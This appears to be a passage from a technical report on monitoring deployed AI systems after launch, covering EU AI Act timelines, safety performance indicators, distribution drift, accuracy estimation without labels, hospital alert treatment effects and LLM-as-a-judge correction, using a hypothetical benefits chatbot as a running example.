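| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 begin to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III |
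| 2 August 2028 | The same sections begin to apply to AI in the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

Article 72 has formally required providers to monitor their systems since 2 August 2026. It belongs to Chapter IX, which is not on the current list of exceptions to that general date, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duty has little practical effect yet because the requirements in Section 2 don't apply, and neither does most of Article 6 in Section 1, which determines which systems are high-risk. According to EUR-Lex, the amended Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),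 a law firm told clients that August 2026 was no longer the start of the full high-risk regime and that transparency was the main new obligation.

Article 72 seems to take practical effect in December 2027, three months after the guidance is due. If the benefits assistant counts as high-risk and a public office launches it before then, the office and its supplier may have until August 2030 to comply. They would be unwise to wait, since claimants can lose money in the meantime.

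### Safety performance indicators for automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles have a stricter model in UL 4600, a safety standard that centres on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each one consists of a metric, a threshold and a link to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and engineers must find out why and respond. They may slow the vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. They may also have to correct the safety case.

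Crossing a threshold refutes the claim, but the claim can still be false when its indicator stays within the threshold. If caseworkers found that 4% of the benefits assistant's answers were wrong, that would refute the claim that claimants can rely on it. Finding 1% wrong would not prove the claim, because the caseworkers might have missed a kind of error they didn't know about.

The standard also distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which warn of harm, such as unexpected activations of a vehicle's fail-safe. UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. The 2% ceiling is a lagging indicator, because thousands of people have read wrong answers by the time the office measures a breach. A useful leading indicator would be the number of rules the agency has changed but the office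 has not yet updated in the assistant's source document, with a threshold of zero. If the office had compared the document on the evening of 31 March with the rules due to take effect the next day, it would have found the outdated income limit before anyone received a wrong answer.

Herd and Heinemann (2026) describe such an indicator in detail in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their system detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a sensitivity of 95.66%, which supports the claim that it performs well enough. During driving, the monitor divides the number of cones missed in each camera frame by the number actually present within a set distance, and counts the frame as a violation if the ratio exceeds the threshold.

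The monitor then sums up a window of frames. With *r* frames that met the threshold and *s* violations, it divides its confidence into three shares:

- belief that the indicator holds: *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief: *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For a window of 100 frames with two violations, belief is 96% and disbelief and uncertainty are about 2% each. After only ten frames without a violation, belief is 83% and uncertainty is 17%, because a shorter record provides less evidence. These figures then update confidence in the original claim, which rises gradually over windows without violations but drops as soon as a violation occurs. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule because they wanted a quick reaction to danger more than an exact statistical estimate.

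Ratiu and colleagues ran the example in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A car on a real road can't tell which cones it has missed, so its engineers would need another source of ground truth. Ratiu and colleagues call their work initial and argue for how indicators should help, but they give no data on whether indicators reduce accidents. The case for copying the method rests on its logic. A team that has to attach each measure to a claim will notice when a measure supports no claim or a claim has no measure.

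### When the measure becomes a target

Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring. Rao and colleagues explain that, under this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, an error rate may stop being a good guide to quality once someone's contract depends on it.

The supplier could easily game the benefits assistant's error ceiling. Suppose 10,000 of each day's 100,000 eligibility questions are hard, and the assistant gets 15% of those wrong but only 1% of the others. That is 2,400 wrong answers, an error rate of 2.4%, which breaches the ceiling. The supplier then instructs the assistant to send every hard question to the telephone line. The error rate among the remaining answers drops to 1%, which meets the condition. This spares 1,500 people a wrong answer, but 8,500 others who would have received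 a correct one now have to telephone.

The office can respond with a second condition that limits the share of eligibility questions the assistant may decline. This prevents the supplier from deciding unnoticed how cautious the assistant should be, though it doesn't settle that question. The office should also ensure that nobody whose pay depends on the result does the grading, and occasionally compare the grades with the agency's final decisions. A determined supplier could still find loopholes, but the vague requirement was easier to game, because a manager who has promised only that "answers should be accurate" can choose a flattering measure afterward.

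The streetlight effect distorts the choice of indicator by favoring the data that is easiest to get. For a chatbot, that might be users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One workshop participant warned that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer them only when they are unhappy. A more serious problem in this case is that a claimant who receives a confident wrong answer may well click "thumbs up".

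If the office writes down the harmful event before it looks at the available data, it can check whether each proposed indicator has the causal link that RIVM recommends. Ratings would probably fail that test. The office may find that it has no good evidence for an important condition. It should then record the condition as unmonitored, which is uncomfortable but better than reporting reassuring figures about something else.

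### Harms that nobody foresaw

Suppose landlords begin asking tenants for a printout of the assistant's answer and treat it as an official decision on the benefit. Some tenants lose a flat because the printout doesn't count as proof or because they refused to share it, even though every answer is correct and the assistant stays far below its ceiling. The office had no condition about this because nobody had thought of it, and a longer list would help only with harms that someone could imagine.

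Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in a complex and changing environment, so they propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-indicators" records any loss that occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. For the benefits office, this would mean counting the claimants who were harmed during weeks when the assistant met every condition. Each case would show that a threshold was too loose, an indicator had missed something, or a condition was absent.

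This only works if the office learns of the harm in some other way, so part of its monitoring has to be open-ended. Every week, a few caseworkers could read complaints, incident reports and a random selection of conversations without a checklist, and describe in their own words anything that seems wrong. When they find the same problem several times, the office writes a condition for it. The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, is broad enough to include such reading, because it covers all the provider's activities to collect and review experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

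Random reading alone will miss rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 causes a new kind of harm, the assistant harms about 70 people a week. Caseworkers who read 200 random answers a week have a 2% chance of seeing a case each week, and about a 65% chance over a year. Complaints reveal such cases faster because they come from the people affected, but many of those people never complain. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can, and one participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. The office could also ask advice centres and tenants' groups what they are hearing, since they would probably learn of a landlord's demand first.

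New findings should change the conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations revise their documented monitoring requirements after model updates, changes of context and new signs of risk, and recalibrate thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes. Recalibration can go wrong, for example if the office raises its ceiling from 2% to 3% in the week after a breach. In that case, it should have to record who made the decision and why another 7,000 wrong answers a week are acceptable.

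## Measuring accuracy when correct answers are late or missing

Accuracy in use is the share of a system's outputs on real cases, over a stated period, that match the correct answers. Test accuracy is the same share for a set of cases collected beforehand with their correct answers. Test accuracy changes only when someone changes the test or the system, while accuracy in use can change every week because the cases do. Staff also often lack the correct answers needed to calculate accuracy in use.

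A hospital may learn within days whether a patient developed an infection, but an agency may take eight weeks to decide a claim. The decisions that reach the benefits office this week concern advice from two months ago. If the office dates each error by the decision, a fault that began on 1 April will appear to begin at the end of May. It should date errors by the advice and treat the latest weeks as incomplete. The agency probably decides simple claims sooner, so the early results for any week will tend to overstate accuracy.

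Some correct answers never arrive. Suppose the benefits assistant tells 6,000 people that they qualify and is wrong about 60 of them. It tells another 4,000 that they don't qualify and is wrong about 400. Its true error rate is 4.6%. All of the 6,000 apply, but only 100 of the 4,000 do, and 10 of those 100 qualify. The agency therefore decides 6,100 claims and contradicts the assistant in 70, an apparent error rate of 1.1%. The other 390 people who were wrongly told they don't qualify never applied, so the agency has no record of those errors.

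Caseworkers who grade a random sample of answers every week avoid this gap because they don't wait for anyone to apply. A hospital can't check risk scores this way because no expert can know in advance whether a patient will fall ill.

### Three kinds of drift

When correct answers are scarce, staff can still monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. Statisticians write p(x) for the mix of inputs and p(y | x) for the chance that each answer is correct for a given input. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the changes that can degrade a clinical model into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

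| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of each correct answer for a given input | A hospital admits more elderly patients, but patients with the same readings face the same risk as before |
| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | What the cases with a given answer look like | Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
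| Concept drift | The chance of each correct answer for a given input | The mix of inputs | The agency lowers its income limit, and claimants go on asking the same questions |

Label shift usually changes the inputs too, since more flu means more coughs and fevers. Someone who sees only the inputs may therefore be unable to tell label shift from covariate shift.

Real changes often don't fit the definition of either covariate shift or label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic, when more people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms of those who are. They argue that raising an alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm.

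### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Their example of a harmless shift has two groups of cases that differ in one measurement, which centres on −2 in one group and +2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A model that splits the groups at zero misclassifies about 2.3% of each. If one group shrinks from 70% of all cases to 30%, the mix of inputs changes drastically, but the error rate stays at about 2.3%.

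This works only because the model is equally accurate on both groups. If its error rate were 2% on the first group and 10% on the second, and the second grew from 30% of cases to 70%, the overall error rate would rise from 4.4% to 7.6%. Staff need to know how the model performs on each group to tell whether a change in the mix matters.

The outdated income limit did harm even though neither the questions nor the assistant's answers changed, so a statistical test on its outputs would not have detected the problem. If 4% of claimants have incomes between the new limit and the old one, the error rate rises from 2% to roughly 6%.

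A busy service can collect enough data to make almost any change statistically significant. If questions about a winter payment rise from 10% to 10.5% of the assistant's 100,000 daily enquiries, a standard test will correctly detect the change, but the office won't learn from this whether claimants get correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for ignoring how much a shift affects performance.

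Podkopaev and Ramdas would warn staff only when the error rate, or another user-chosen measure of risk, has risen by more than a set tolerance. Their method requires some correct answers, though these may come late and in batches. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a loss of performance only after detecting a shift. This reduces the number of correct answers needed when the shift is visible in the inputs, but not for concept drift, because their test for concept drift uses correct answers as well as inputs. A hospital that skipped that test could miss a failure like the income limit.

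### Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

Many predictive systems attach a probability to each output. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen, so that 30% of patients given a 30% risk of illness fall ill. Staff can use calibrated probabilities to estimate accuracy before they know any outcomes.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the arithmetic for one such method, confidence-based performance estimation, part of the open-source library NannyML. Suppose software estimates five patients' infection risks at 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and warns nurses about anyone at 50% or above.

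- Among the three flagged patients, the expected number of infections is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, which leaves 0.7 false alarms.
- Among the other two, the expected number of missed infections is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which leaves 1.6 patients whom the software rightly did not flag.

The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6) / 5, or 78%. The estimated sensitivity is 2.3 / 2.7, or 85%. The estimated precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who fall ill, is 2.3 / 3, or 77%. Five patients are far too few for reliable estimates, but over thousands of patients the chance variation averages out.

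The weak point is calibration. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their raw probabilities give too rosy an estimate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, avoid taking the probabilities at face value. Their method, average thresholded confidence, works as follows:

1. Take cases from before release whose correct answers are known, and note the model's confidence in each output.
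2. Find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate on those cases.
3. Among new cases without correct answers, count the share that falls below the same level. That share is the estimated error rate.

For example, a model might get 80 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and exactly 80 of its 1,000 outputs might have a confidence below 62%. These needn't be the 80 wrong outputs, since only the totals have to match. If 1,300 of next month's 10,000 outputs fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 13%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

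The method depends on the 62% level still fitting the new cases. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some other level would fit them exactly, but nobody can find it without the correct answers. The old level worked very well in their experiments, but it may not work as well when the data shifts in other ways.

These methods suit systems that choose among fixed categories. The benefits assistant writes paragraphs, and the probability it calculates for each next word isn't the probability that its advice is right. An office could use another model to grade the answers, but it would then have to measure how often the grader is wrong.

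### Why no method can work under every kind of shift

Garg and colleagues also proved a limit on every method of this sort, including their own. Even if staff know everything about the old cases, their correct answers and the new inputs, they can't always work out the model's accuracy on the new cases. If they assume nothing about the model, they can do so only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possibility for p(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers. Otherwise, several error rates fit the same data.

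In a hypothetical clinic, software flags every patient who has a cough. Last month, 260 of 1,000 patients had a cough, and the software was wrong for 20% of all patients. This month, 440 of 1,000 have a cough. The table lists three possible reasons for the increase.

| What happened | Ill, with cough | Healthy, with cough | Ill, no cough | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month, for comparison | 80 | 180 | 20 | 20% |
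| More coughing patients come, each as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift) | 135 | 305 | 15 | 32% |
| An outbreak makes more people ill, with the usual symptoms (label shift) | 320 | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| Smoke from a wildfire makes healthy people cough | 80 | 360 | 20 | 38% |

In each case the software receives the same inputs and flags the same 440 patients with the same confidence. Any formula that uses only this information will give the same error rate for all three cases, so that rate will be wrong for at least two of them.

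Importance weighting, a common approach, reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones. Here each old case with a cough would count 44/26 times and each case without one 56/74 times, which gives an error rate of 32%. This estimate is correct if the change was a covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged, and that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about the source of a change.

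*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only a few features change along with the labels. This assumption covers more situations, but unlabelled data still can't confirm it.

The clinic could find out which of these changes had happened by testing some patients. Of 50 patients with a cough, about 15 would be ill under the covariate shift, 36 in the outbreak and 9 after the wildfire.

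### How close the estimates come

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They tested performance estimates on six image tasks and 6,572 test settings, including skin lesions photographed at other institutions and MRI scans from other scanners. In each setting, they hid the known correct answers from the estimator and measured how far its estimate was from the true performance.

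Li and colleagues' improvement addresses an imbalance between common and rare categories. A model trained mostly on harmless moles tends to be overconfident when it reports a harmless mole and underconfident when it reports something rare. If engineers apply one correction to all categories, the overall figure may be right while the figures for individual categories get worse. Li and colleagues instead fit a separate correction for each category, then average the results of several methods.

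The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true performance in the classification tasks. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Measure | Best earlier method | Combined method of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
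| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

An accuracy estimate that is typically off by three percentage points could reveal a drop from 95% to 70%, but it would be of little use for checking a 2% limit on errors. The sensitivity figures are more worrying, because a hospital usually cares most about the patients its software misses. If the hospital requires warnings for at least 80% of infections, an estimate of 80% with a typical error of 16 points can't show whether the software meets that requirement.

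The results were better for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion in a scan. The average gap for the F1 score fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points on two-dimensional images and from 16.1 to 7.7 on three-dimensional images. In the classification tasks, however, 190 of the 197 shifts were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and only seven were real changes of institution. Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a hospital with a new task might not do as well.

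They intend the method for changes in how a hospital acquires its images, such as a new scanner. Users should make sure that the labels still mean the same thing and that the patients come from a similar population, ideally with a similar prevalence of disease. If precision matters and the disease is very rare, they advise treating the estimate as "indicative only". Under more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small sample with correct answers.

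### Making the most of a few correct answers

A random sample of checked cases requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but a small one is imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true answers with guesses for all the other cases. In its simplest form, this type of estimate is

average guessed error for all cases + average of (actual error − guessed error) for the checked cases.

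Suppose a model's confidence scores imply an error rate of 8% across 10,000 cases. Staff check 200 of them at random and find an error rate of 12%. The scores for those 200 implied 9%, so the sample happened to contain slightly harder cases than average. The scores underestimated the sample's error rate by 3 points, so the combined estimate for all 10,000 cases is 8% + 3%, or 11%. The sample alone would have given 12%.

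The guesses can be badly biased without ruining the result, because the checked cases correct for the bias. If the guesses are also unrelated to the real errors, combining them with the checked cases is no better than using the checked cases alone, and can be worse because the guesses add noise.

Staff can also choose when to collect correct answers. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks a gradual shift by matching each batch of unlabelled cases to the one before it, back to the original cases with known answers. The accuracy estimate becomes less certain as the chain grows, which triggers a request for new labels. This could suit a patient population that ages over several years. A benefit rule can change overnight rather than gradually, so the office should check a sample of cases whenever the law changes, however certain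 the estimate seems.

### A failing language that the average hides

Suppose 5% of the benefits assistant's enquiries are in Welsh, and an update raises the error rate in Welsh from 2% to 12% while the rate in English stays at 2%. The overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, 5,000 are in Welsh, and the number of wrong Welsh answers rises from 100 to 600 a day.

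As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, a sample of 1,000 answers from all users could easily fail to show the rise. A sample of 200 graded Welsh answers should contain about 24 errors instead of the usual four. The overall error rate would even fall to 1.9% if the same update lowered the English rate from 2% to 1.4%.

If the caseworkers sample each language separately, they must weight each language's error rate by its share of enquiries to get the overall rate, which here is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. If they instead grade 200 answers in each language and pool the results, they will find that 7% are wrong, because Welsh makes up half of the sample but only 5% of enquiries.

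Confidence-based estimates of accuracy offer little help with small groups. When Li and colleagues tested a model only on the two rarest categories in its training data, existing methods misjudged its accuracy by 27 points on average. The team's separate corrections reduced the average error to 21.7 points, which is still too large for practical use.

Language is an easy case because the office records it. Dolin and colleagues separate the data a model uses from other clinical and demographic facts about the patient, and staff can use those other facts to look for affected groups. A hospital could then discover that a model does worse for patients with a certain disability, even though the disability isn't among the model's inputs. To do this, the hospital needs a record of the disability and enough patients in the group whose correct answers are known.

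### An alert that works and therefore looks wrong

A hospital alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 150 of these deteriorations. The hospital then records deterioration in only 150 of the flagged patients, so the alert's measured precision is 15%, when it would have been 30% if the doctors had ignored every alert.

Treatment also lowers measured sensitivity. Suppose another 100 patients deteriorate without an alert. The software flagged 300 of the 400 patients who were truly at risk, or 75%, but only 150 of the 250 who deteriorated, so its measured sensitivity is 60%. If the hospital responded to the alerts more effectively and saved 270 of the 300, measured precision would drop to 3% and measured sensitivity to 23%, even though the software's predictions were just as accurate.

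A hospital that had set a minimum precision of 20% would now switch the alert off, and 150 more patients would deteriorate. Retraining the model on the new records can do similar damage. The model would learn that patients like these have a 15% risk, which is their risk with treatment, and it might stop flagging them even though their risk without treatment is 30%.

The hospital can't tell from its records which explanation is right. If the model's true precision had fallen to 15% and doctors ignored its alerts, the records would show the same 1,000 alerts and 150 deteriorations. As with the coughing patients, the hospital needs information from another source.

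One source of correct answers is a silent trial before launch, in which the software scores patients but nobody sees the alerts, so its advice doesn't affect the outcomes. The trial measures initial precision properly but can't detect a later decline.

The hospital could also withhold a random tenth of the alerts after launch. Of 100 withheld alerts, about 30 would precede a deterioration, which is enough to estimate the true precision to within about nine percentage points either way. However, treatment would have prevented 15 of those deteriorations. An ethics committee might allow withholding while nobody knows whether the alert helps, but would have good reason to refuse once there is evidence that it does.

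For some conditions, a test taken before treatment can supply the ground truth. If nurses draw blood when the alert appears and before the patient receives antibiotics, the result shows whether there was an infection, and the drugs can't affect it. The hospital would also have to test some patients without alerts to find out what the software misses, and blood tests can miss infections too.

Counting every treated patient as a true case, even if nothing bad followed, can inflate an alert's measured precision, since the alert itself may have prompted the treatment. If doctors treat 800 of 1,000 flagged patients because of the alert, the measured precision will be at least 80%, even if hundreds of those patients were never in danger.

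The hospital could instead measure whether the alert achieves its purpose by comparing the total number of patients who deteriorate in wards with and without it. In the example, that number falls from 400 to 250. Introducing the alert in randomly chosen wards first would help to rule out other explanations, such as a change in staffing. The comparison measures the combined effect of the software, doctors and treatment, so if the benefit later shrinks, the hospital still has to find out which of them has changed.

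A wrong refusal by the benefits assistant removes evidence of the error, so the assistant appears more accurate than it is. Successful alerts have the opposite effect, because they remove evidence that the alert was correct.

### What hospitals have found

A deployed model can be less accurate than its developer reported. The best-known example is a sepsis alert by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.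 Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when these results appeared. Epic has since revised the model, so they describe an earlier version. The study covered only one institution, but it is still a good example of what a hospital can learn by comparing stored scores with outcomes.

Much less is known about how many medical AI tools are monitored. Dolin and colleagues, citing a review, report that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure appears to come from a 2024 paper by Muralidharan and colleagues. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found that 9% contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, which is slightly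 different from a plan. Manufacturers may monitor devices without saying so in these documents, and hospitals may monitor them independently. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how many devices go unmonitored, but it does show that an outsider could seldom tell from the approval documents whether a device is monitored.

Hospitals are often unsure whether their AI systems' outputs are correct. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% reported encountering an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% didn't know. Nine percent, about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The results are weak evidence of how common errors are, because the numbers are small and people who answer such a survey may be unusually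 interested in the subject. The 35% who didn't know are perhaps more informative, since finding errors is close to their job.

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work at a conference in November. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring devices over time in clinical settings. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

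Yesil (2026), a physician, writes in the blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available soon. Yesil says more than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that software has interpreted, but if the doctor only glances at them, the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors the doctor catches. It could find out by having a second specialist reread a random sample, including images on which the doctor and software agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors they share.

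A national system will also have to account for treatment effects. If its dashboards compare devices by the share of alerts that precede a deterioration, software will look worse at hospitals that respond quickly to alerts than at hospitals that ignore them, because prompt treatment prevents some deteriorations. ECRI would need to collect data on what staff did after each alert, and preferably results from silent trials, before anyone could use the comparison to rank devices.

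## Using one model to grade another model's live answers

The benefits assistant can word a correct answer in many ways, so software can't check an answer by matching it against a stored one, and someone has to read it. Caseworkers would need more than 3,300 hours to read one day's 100,000 answers at two minutes each.

Many organisations therefore use an automated judge, a model that grades another system's outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists continuous monitoring and low cost among its advantages, but notes that most users either treat the judge's grades as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at a NIST workshop asked how human annotation should work alongside a "model as a judge". One answer is for the judge to supply most of the grades while people grade enough answers to measure its error.

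### From a sample of answers to a score

The office could run a judge as follows:

1. Write a rubric that defines a materially wrong answer, with examples.
2. Each Monday, draw a random sample of the previous week's answers in each language.
3. Give the judge the rubric, the claimant's question, the assistant's answer and the agency's current rules, and ask whether the answer is materially wrong and why.
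4. Have caseworkers grade a smaller random sample, which the judge also grades, without seeing its verdicts.
5. Use the answers that both have graded to correct the judge's overall result.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares grades from GPT-5.4 with grades from three people for a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Each grader gave the chatbot's answers to 43 test questions 0 to 2 points for groundedness, meaning whether the chatbot's source documents supported the answer, and 0 to 2 for correctness. GPT-5.4's prompt included three graded examples and the passages that the chatbot had retrieved. Its average score for groundedness was almost the same as the people's, but its average for correctness was 0.2 points higher. The people also agreed with each other less often on correctness, with all three giving the same score on 56%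 of the answers, compared with 90% for groundedness.

A judge that checks only groundedness would miss the outdated income limit because the assistant's wrong answers match its outdated document. The office therefore has to get the judge's copy of the rules directly from the agency, not from the assistant's files.

### Correcting the flagged rate

As with any detector, the share of answers that a judge flags is not the share that are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let *t* be the true share of wrong answers, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge flags *t* × *s* of all answers rightly and (1 − *t*) × *f* wrongly, so

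flagged rate = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f* = *f* + *t* × (*s* − *f*).

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *f*) gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the benefits assistant's answers and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its false-positive rate is 3%, the assistant's true error rate is 3/77, or 3.9%, which is above the office's 2% ceiling. If its false-positive rate is 5%, the true error rate is 1/75, or 1.3%, so an uncertainty of two percentage points in the judge's false-positive rate can change whether the assistant passes.

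The false-positive rate matters more than sensitivity here because the vast majority of answers are correct. With a false-positive rate of 3%, any sensitivity between 70% and 90% gives a true error rate between 3.4% and 4.5%, which is over the ceiling. Caseworkers would have to grade about 1,500 correct answers to measure a false-positive rate of around 4% to within one percentage point.

A judge model can agree with people on most answers and still badly misestimate how often a model is wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, a judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. But the judge marked 37.9% of them wrong and the people only 28.0%, partly because the judge failed answers that were accurate but short on detail. The published counts imply that the judge flagged 96.8% of the answers people marked wrong (its sensitivity) and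 15.0% of those they marked right (its false-positive rate). At those rates, it would flag 16.6% of the answers from an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people on 98% of that assistant's answers but catch none of its errors. The office should therefore ask how often a judge passes wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones, because an agreement rate alone is of very little use.

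The correction becomes unstable when the judge is only slightly better than guessing. If it flags 30% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the overall flagged rate shifts the result by ten points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises evaluators to report this difference, known as Youden's J, and to make weaker claims when it is low.

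### Combining many judged answers with a few human ones

The office can also correct for the judge's mistakes without working out its sensitivity or false-positive rate. The prediction-powered estimate, described earlier with a model's own confidence scores as the guesses, works equally well with a judge's verdicts. The office starts with the share of answers the judge marks wrong in a large sample. On a smaller set graded by both people and the judge, it subtracts the share the judge marked wrong from the share people marked wrong, then adds the result to the first figure.

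Suppose the judge model marks 6% of 50,000 answers as wrong. On 1,000 other answers, people mark 3.5% as wrong and the judge marks 5.5%. The judge's rate is 2 percentage points too high on these, so the corrected estimate of the error rate for the 50,000 answers is 6% − 2%, or 4%.

How precise this is depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as

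*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *g*²)/*m*,

where *p* is the judge's error rate on the *n* answers that only it graded, *d* is the share of the *m* shared answers on which judge and people disagree, and *g* is the gap between their averages. Suppose the judge flagged 28 of the 35 answers that people marked wrong and 27 of the other 965. They then disagree on 34 answers, and the margin of error is about 1.2 points.

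The table compares this with other uses of the same data. The "tuned" version counts only part of the difference between the judge's two rates, 6% and 5.5%, using the weight that makes the margin as small as possible. Here that weight is about one half.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 50,000 answers | 6.0% | ±0.2 |
| People alone, 1,000 answers | 3.5% | ±1.1 |
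| Error-rate correction | 4.1% | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 4.0% | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, tuned | 3.7% | ±0.9 |

The judge's uncorrected figure is the most misleading, even though it has the narrowest margin of error. That margin reflects only chance in which answers were graded, and grading more of them would not remove the figure's bias. Every other method's estimate for the assistant is above the 2% ceiling, even at the lower end of the estimate's margin. Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples.

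The estimate assumes that the 1,000 answers were sampled at random from the same week as the 50,000. If caseworkers picked answers that people had complained about, the gap they measured might not apply to ordinary answers. The judge's model, instructions and rubric also have to be the same for both groups.

The other big assumption is that the human grades are right. If caseworkers wrongly fail 1% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% will look like about 3%, and the prediction-powered estimate will include the same mistake. Lee and colleagues likewise assume that people agree or have a set way of resolving disagreements. The office could have two caseworkers grade each answer separately and a third settle any differences.

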